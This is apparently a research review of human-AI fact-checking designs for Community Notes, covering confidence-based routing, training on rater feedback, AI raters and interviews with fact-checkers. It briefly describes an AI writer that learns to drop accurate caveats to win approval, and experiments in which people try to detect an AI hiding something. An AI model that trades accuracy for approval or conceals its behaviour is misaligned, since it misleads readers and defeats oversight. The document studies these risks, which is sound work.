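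Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People were mostly adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

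The other kind of help broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This worked for some factual questions but failed on every deception question. Given a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something, GPT-5-mini produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that.

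### Where the results agree and clash

The experiments used different tasks, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable with one another. The comparison within each row is more informative.

| Experiment and AI model | People alone | AI alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6% (majority vote) | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o | 68.9% | 73.3% | 74.9% |
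| *Confirmation bias*, GPT-4 | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 74% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% (majority vote) | 68.9% | 69.3% |

People and AI together beat the AI alone only when there was a rule for which cases people should decide. When people had the final say on every case, they did not beat the AI alone, even with its help. This held in the first three experiments, which used different models and different kinds of help. For a project like Community Notes, these results suggest that choosing which notes people should rate may matter more than giving raters a better assistant.

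The gains were largest where people were not far behind the AI. They almost disappeared in the test with GPT-5-mini, where people were 19 points behind, and in the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap can't be the only cause, because the AIs also differed in how well their confidence predicted their errors. A strong AI whose confidence reliably showed where it was likely to be wrong could still benefit from a few human checks. Confidence was a good guide to errors for a model trained specifically to check sentences, but a poor one for a general model answering many kinds of question.

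Results for debate were also mixed. Debate did best compared with an adviser who was wrong half the time, and showed no overall benefit compared with an AI that was usually right or with no AI at all. So debate may be most useful when people have reason to distrust the AI, which is also when oversight is most needed.

### What the experiments leave out

All of these studies paid their participants, and some paid well. A freelancer in the GPT-4 experiment spent 20 minutes on a question for $17.50, while R Street assumes that an unpaid Community Notes rater spends a minute and a half on a note. Volunteers may care more about the subject than paid participants do, but they are unlikely to spend 20 minutes on every claim.

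The researchers also needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy and set a threshold for routing. A live project often has to judge a claim within hours of an event, before anyone has established the facts. It could use older claims to set the threshold, but an AI's confidence about last year's news may be a poor guide to its accuracy on today's.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat the checking system. On X, people could learn what kind of false claim the AI confidently accepts and write more of them. Under confidence-based routing, no person would see those claims, because people check only the cases where the AI is unsure. A project could guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, though this would use some of the time that routing saves.

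Routing could also make it harder to keep volunteers, because it would leave them only the cases the AI couldn't resolve. Newcomers to Stack Overflow often started with simple questions, and the site lost many of these newcomers once a chatbot could answer such questions. The practised raters in the Google DeepMind experiments became much more accurate over time, but a volunteer who sees only the hardest claims may leave before gaining that experience. None of these experiments tested whether volunteers would stay, because their participants were paid and had no reason to continue afterward.

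## Proposed designs for checking with AI, and what fact-checkers think of them

In the experiments, people and AI did best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. The design that Li and colleagues proposed for Community Notes in 2025 does not allow this. AI and people both write notes, but only people rate them, because the researchers think trust in a note depends on who approved it, not who wrote it. Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X, which has since built much of the design.

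### People rate, and their ratings train the AI

Ratings also serve to train the AI writers, in a process Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. A model learns from past ratings to predict how raters with different views would judge a new note.
2. An AI writer drafts a note, and the bridging formula turns the predicted ratings into an expected score.
3. Training adjusts the writer so that its later drafts get higher expected scores.

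A writer trained this way may get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. Suppose an accurate note has an expected score of 0.38 because it includes a caveat that the evidence is incomplete, while a smoother version that omits the caveat gets 0.45. Training would favour the smoother version. Li and colleagues expect this risk to grow as AI improves, since a capable model can find respectable-looking sources for almost any claim.

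They also fear that AI notes will converge on one bland style, that people will lose interest in writing and perhaps in rating, and that the remaining raters will have more notes than they can handle. They suggest, among other remedies, rewarding AI writers for trying unusual approaches and grouping near-identical notes so that raters see only a few different ones.

The design depends on raters noticing when a persuasive note is wrong. Specialists could test this by checking a random sample of the AI notes that X has shown every few months. If the share of false notes rose while raters approved as many notes as before, their ratings would be a poor guide for training. The medical professionals who judged 97% of COVID-19 notes accurate made that assessment before X admitted AI writers, so it doesn't establish whether raters catch false AI notes.

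Li and colleagues also wanted many developers to compete. X opened its system to outsiders, but DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026. In June those accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 were shown. An unpaid outsider could hardly afford to draft that many, and would have to pay for data from X that the company's engineers get free.

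### How far a million ratings go

Volunteers gave about 33.6 million ratings in the nearly seven months that R Street studied, or roughly 1.15 million a week. R Street's figures are 908 ratings per human note shown and 304 per AI note shown. At a million ratings a week, X could show about 1,100 human notes or 3,290 AI notes. Better writing would triple the number of notes shown, but after that X would need more ratings, or fewer ratings per note, to show more.

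This calculation makes several assumptions:

- **Ratings can move from one note to another.** In practice, raters mostly see notes on posts in their own feeds, and a note may lack raters from one particular camp.
- **AI notes would still take 304 ratings each if AI wrote all of them.** AI writers have so far worked on posts that users had asked about, and other posts would probably take more.
- **Volunteers keep rating as much as before.** Miller and colleagues suggest that people may stay longer if more of their ratings lead to a shown note, but they give no data on this.
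- **All ratings are equally careful.** *The Laziness of the Crowd* argues that raters avoid effort, in which case a million ratings contain less checking on hard subjects than on easy ones.

The ratings needed per shown note can fall further. X's AI writer wrote 52% of shown notes in June 2026, but its notes received only 22% of ratings, so everyone else's notes took nearly four times as many ratings for each one shown. Since a note effectively needs ten ratings, a million ratings could support 100,000 shown notes, but only if almost every proposed note passed with the minimum number. Raters who approve nearly everything don't provide much of a check.

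X could also get more from the ratings it already has. In Laprevotte's replay of old ratings, publishing by precedent would have shown 35,945 notes that X's system had not, but missed about a quarter of those it had. Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes, so that a note on an old photograph could appear on 50 new posts that misuse the same picture. This would work only if software could tell when two posts make the same claim. If raters often judged the reused notes irrelevant, X would have to go back to having each one rated separately.

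### Notes, track records and sources across the web

Forethought proposes extending notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet. A reader's browser would display a short card with context and links beside a doubtful claim. Forethought estimates that having AI consider a post and draft a note would cost between one and ten US cents, which is trivial if thousands of people will read the note. Human ratings would be much harder to supply. If each note took 304 ratings, 100,000 notes a week would require about 30 million ratings a week.

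The design therefore has a model predict whether a large consensus of readers would find a note helpful, and the note can go live on that prediction, before readers react. Their later reactions show whether the model was right.

X's experience suggests that such predictions are not yet reliable enough. Its AI writer screens drafts with models trained to predict approval, yet X showed only about 9% of the notes the writer submitted. This is an imperfect test, because many of the other notes had too few ratings to pass and some might have been good.

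Another of Forethought's designs tracks the reliability of public figures. AI would collect a person's past statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did. On disputed subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. Wikipedia's editors argue over this choice because they have to make it for everyone. Leaving it to users avoids the argument, but two users could then see opposite ratings of the same politician.

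A third design traces claims to their origin. Software would split a document into claims, follow each one back through its citations to the original data or witness, and score every link in the chain. It could reveal, for example, that ten articles all rely on one press release. Forethought acknowledges that errors could accumulate. If the software follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it will follow a whole chain of ten links correctly only about 60% of the time.

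| Forethought's design | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on any website | AI can predict which notes readers with different views will find helpful, even on new subjects | Randomly chosen readers reject many of the notes that went live on a prediction |
| Reliability tracking | A person's record predicts how reliable their next statements will be | Scores from one year say little about accuracy in the next |
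| Tracing claims | Software can follow long chains of sources with few errors | Researchers who trace a sample by hand often arrive at different origins |

All three also need people to use them. Forethought expects few readers to seek out such tools, and hopes that platforms and browsers will build them in.

### AI in place of raters

If ratings are scarce, AI could supply them. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested simulated raters based on 200 people from an earlier experiment. They gave small language models each person's age, education, political views and other characteristics. The simulated raters chose a web page as evidence, then judged political and social statements on a six-point scale from blatantly false to true. As a crowd, they classified 70 statements more accurately than the real people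 had. The statements were from 2022, though, so the models' training data may have included professional verdicts on them.

The simulated raters' answers hardly varied with the politics they were assigned. Costabile and colleagues consider this an advantage because it means less bias. But it is a serious flaw for a bridging score, because if 500 simulated conservatives and 500 simulated progressives answer alike, their agreement is no better evidence than one model's opinion.

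AI agents may also agree too readily when they discuss a question as a group. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated the discussions of 100 human groups about a logic puzzle, giving each AI agent the answer that one participant had held beforehand. In comparisons that accounted for people who said little or nothing, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Agreement among the agents did not indicate that their answer was correct. Raters on Community Notes vote separately, so this result is most relevant to designs in which AI raters discuss a note before rating it.

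Newer models also rate notes differently from people. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ratings of 2,000 notes from Weibo, a Chinese social network whose staff review notes centrally. The ratings covered qualities such as evidence and objectivity. For GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1, the average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.21 and 0.25, and the models tended to score notes too low. But smaller models trained specifically for the task did no better than Gemini, so the human ratings may be hard to predict. Those ratings came from six annotators, who can't represent a large and divided public.

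An AI rater may also share the AI writer's mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes that overlooked Donald Trump's second term. Human raters stopped those notes, but an AI rater built on the same out-of-date model might have approved them.

AI raters can stand in for people only if they disagree where people would. X could test this by having AI rate notes in the background while people rate them as usual. The AI raters would fail the test if simulated raters from both camps approved notes that real members of one camp rejected. Matching people's ratings on old notes would not be enough, because opinions shift with the news.

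Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a compromise for evaluating AI systems in which AI rates everything, people rate a sample, and the human ratings correct the AI's. Suppose AI approves 70% of 1,000 notes. If people check a random 100 and approve ten percentage points fewer than the AI did on those same notes, the corrected estimate is 60%. Kim would collect more human ratings on the kinds of cases where AI ratings predict human ratings poorly.

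This method estimates the overall quality of a set of notes, but doesn't identify which ones are good. X could use it to set an AI writer's daily quota, but would still need another way to decide whether to show a particular note. The estimate also depends on a representative sample. If a second random sample gave a very different correction, the first would have been too small or biased.

### AI notes depend on reporters

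Every AI note in R Street's data linked to a source, compared with 88% of human notes. The AI writers relied heavily on news agencies, broadcasters and professional fact-checkers, including Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. People more often linked to other posts on X or to a service that detects cryptocurrency scams.

An early AI note writer illustrates this dependence. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the developer nathanpmyoung, describes a program that searches the web, drafts a note from what it finds, and checks that the linked page supports the note. The program tended to claim that something had not happened because its search had found no report of it, so the developer instructed it never to mention a lack of evidence unless the linked source did.

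That rule prevents false denials, but it also stops the program from refuting a fresh rumour until somebody has investigated. DiResta found the same with election rumours, where someone who knows the circumstances has to find out what happened. AI can then spread the finding faster and in more places. Fewer fact-checking projects are operating than two years ago, so AI writers may have fewer findings to spread. One could measure how much AI depends on reporters by comparing AI notes written before and after the first news report on a claim. If the early notes were just as accurate, AI would need reporters less than these cases suggest.

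### What fact-checkers want

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers between May and September 2025. They found candidates through grant records, conference programmes, mailing lists and recommendations from earlier interviewees. All the interviewees used generative AI in their work and worked for members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires an independent review of its members' standards. Their organisations operated in 41 countries.

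Many of the fact-checkers liked the principle of community notes but not how platforms had carried it out. One called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They valued notes for covering local issues and emerging claims that professionals don't have time for, and some followed them for leads. They complained that notes appear too late, that nobody knows who writes or rates them, and that a loud minority can decide what counts as helpful. They wanted AI to summarise evidence, find existing fact-checks and draft notes under human supervision, but not to decide alone what is true.

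The disagreements were mostly about emphasis. One participant regarded AI as part of the solution to misinformation on a large scale. Another worried more that platforms' AI is built in one part of the world and misinterprets questions from elsewhere. Opinions of the notes ranged from praise for some that met professional standards to doubts about contributors' motives and expertise. Bozkurt and colleagues don't count how many people held each view, so it is hard to tell how divided the group was.

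They used these interviews to develop a three-part model. AI sorts the posts that users flag. Contributors write quick notes on simple claims, such as an old picture presented as new, and fact-checkers investigate claims that are complex or could do serious harm. Contributors can also pass difficult cases to the fact-checkers, whose work the platforms would help fund.

This division of labour depends on AI recognising a difficult or dangerous claim before anyone has checked it. The routing experiments give some reason to doubt that it can, since a general model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An audit that regularly found harmful falsehoods among the posts marked as simple would show that this division of labour does not work.

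It also conflicts with Li and colleagues' idea of where trust comes from. If fact-checkers could publish a finding about election fraud without approval from both camps, more false posts would get a correction, but the camp that objected might dismiss it as an elite's verdict. If they needed that approval, many of their findings would never appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined. This fits the fact-checkers' complaint that community notes work badly on contentious subjects.

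Interviews are good at showing how professionals use notes and what they fear, including problems nobody has measured yet. They can't establish how common those problems are or whether the proposed model would work. Fact-checkers also have a stake in whether it would, because Meta replaced its paid fact-checking partnerships in the United States with community notes. The interviews ended in the month X admitted its first AI writers, so participants' comments about AI-written notes were mostly predictions. The selection rules also excluded fact-checkers who avoid AI, who might have been more critical.
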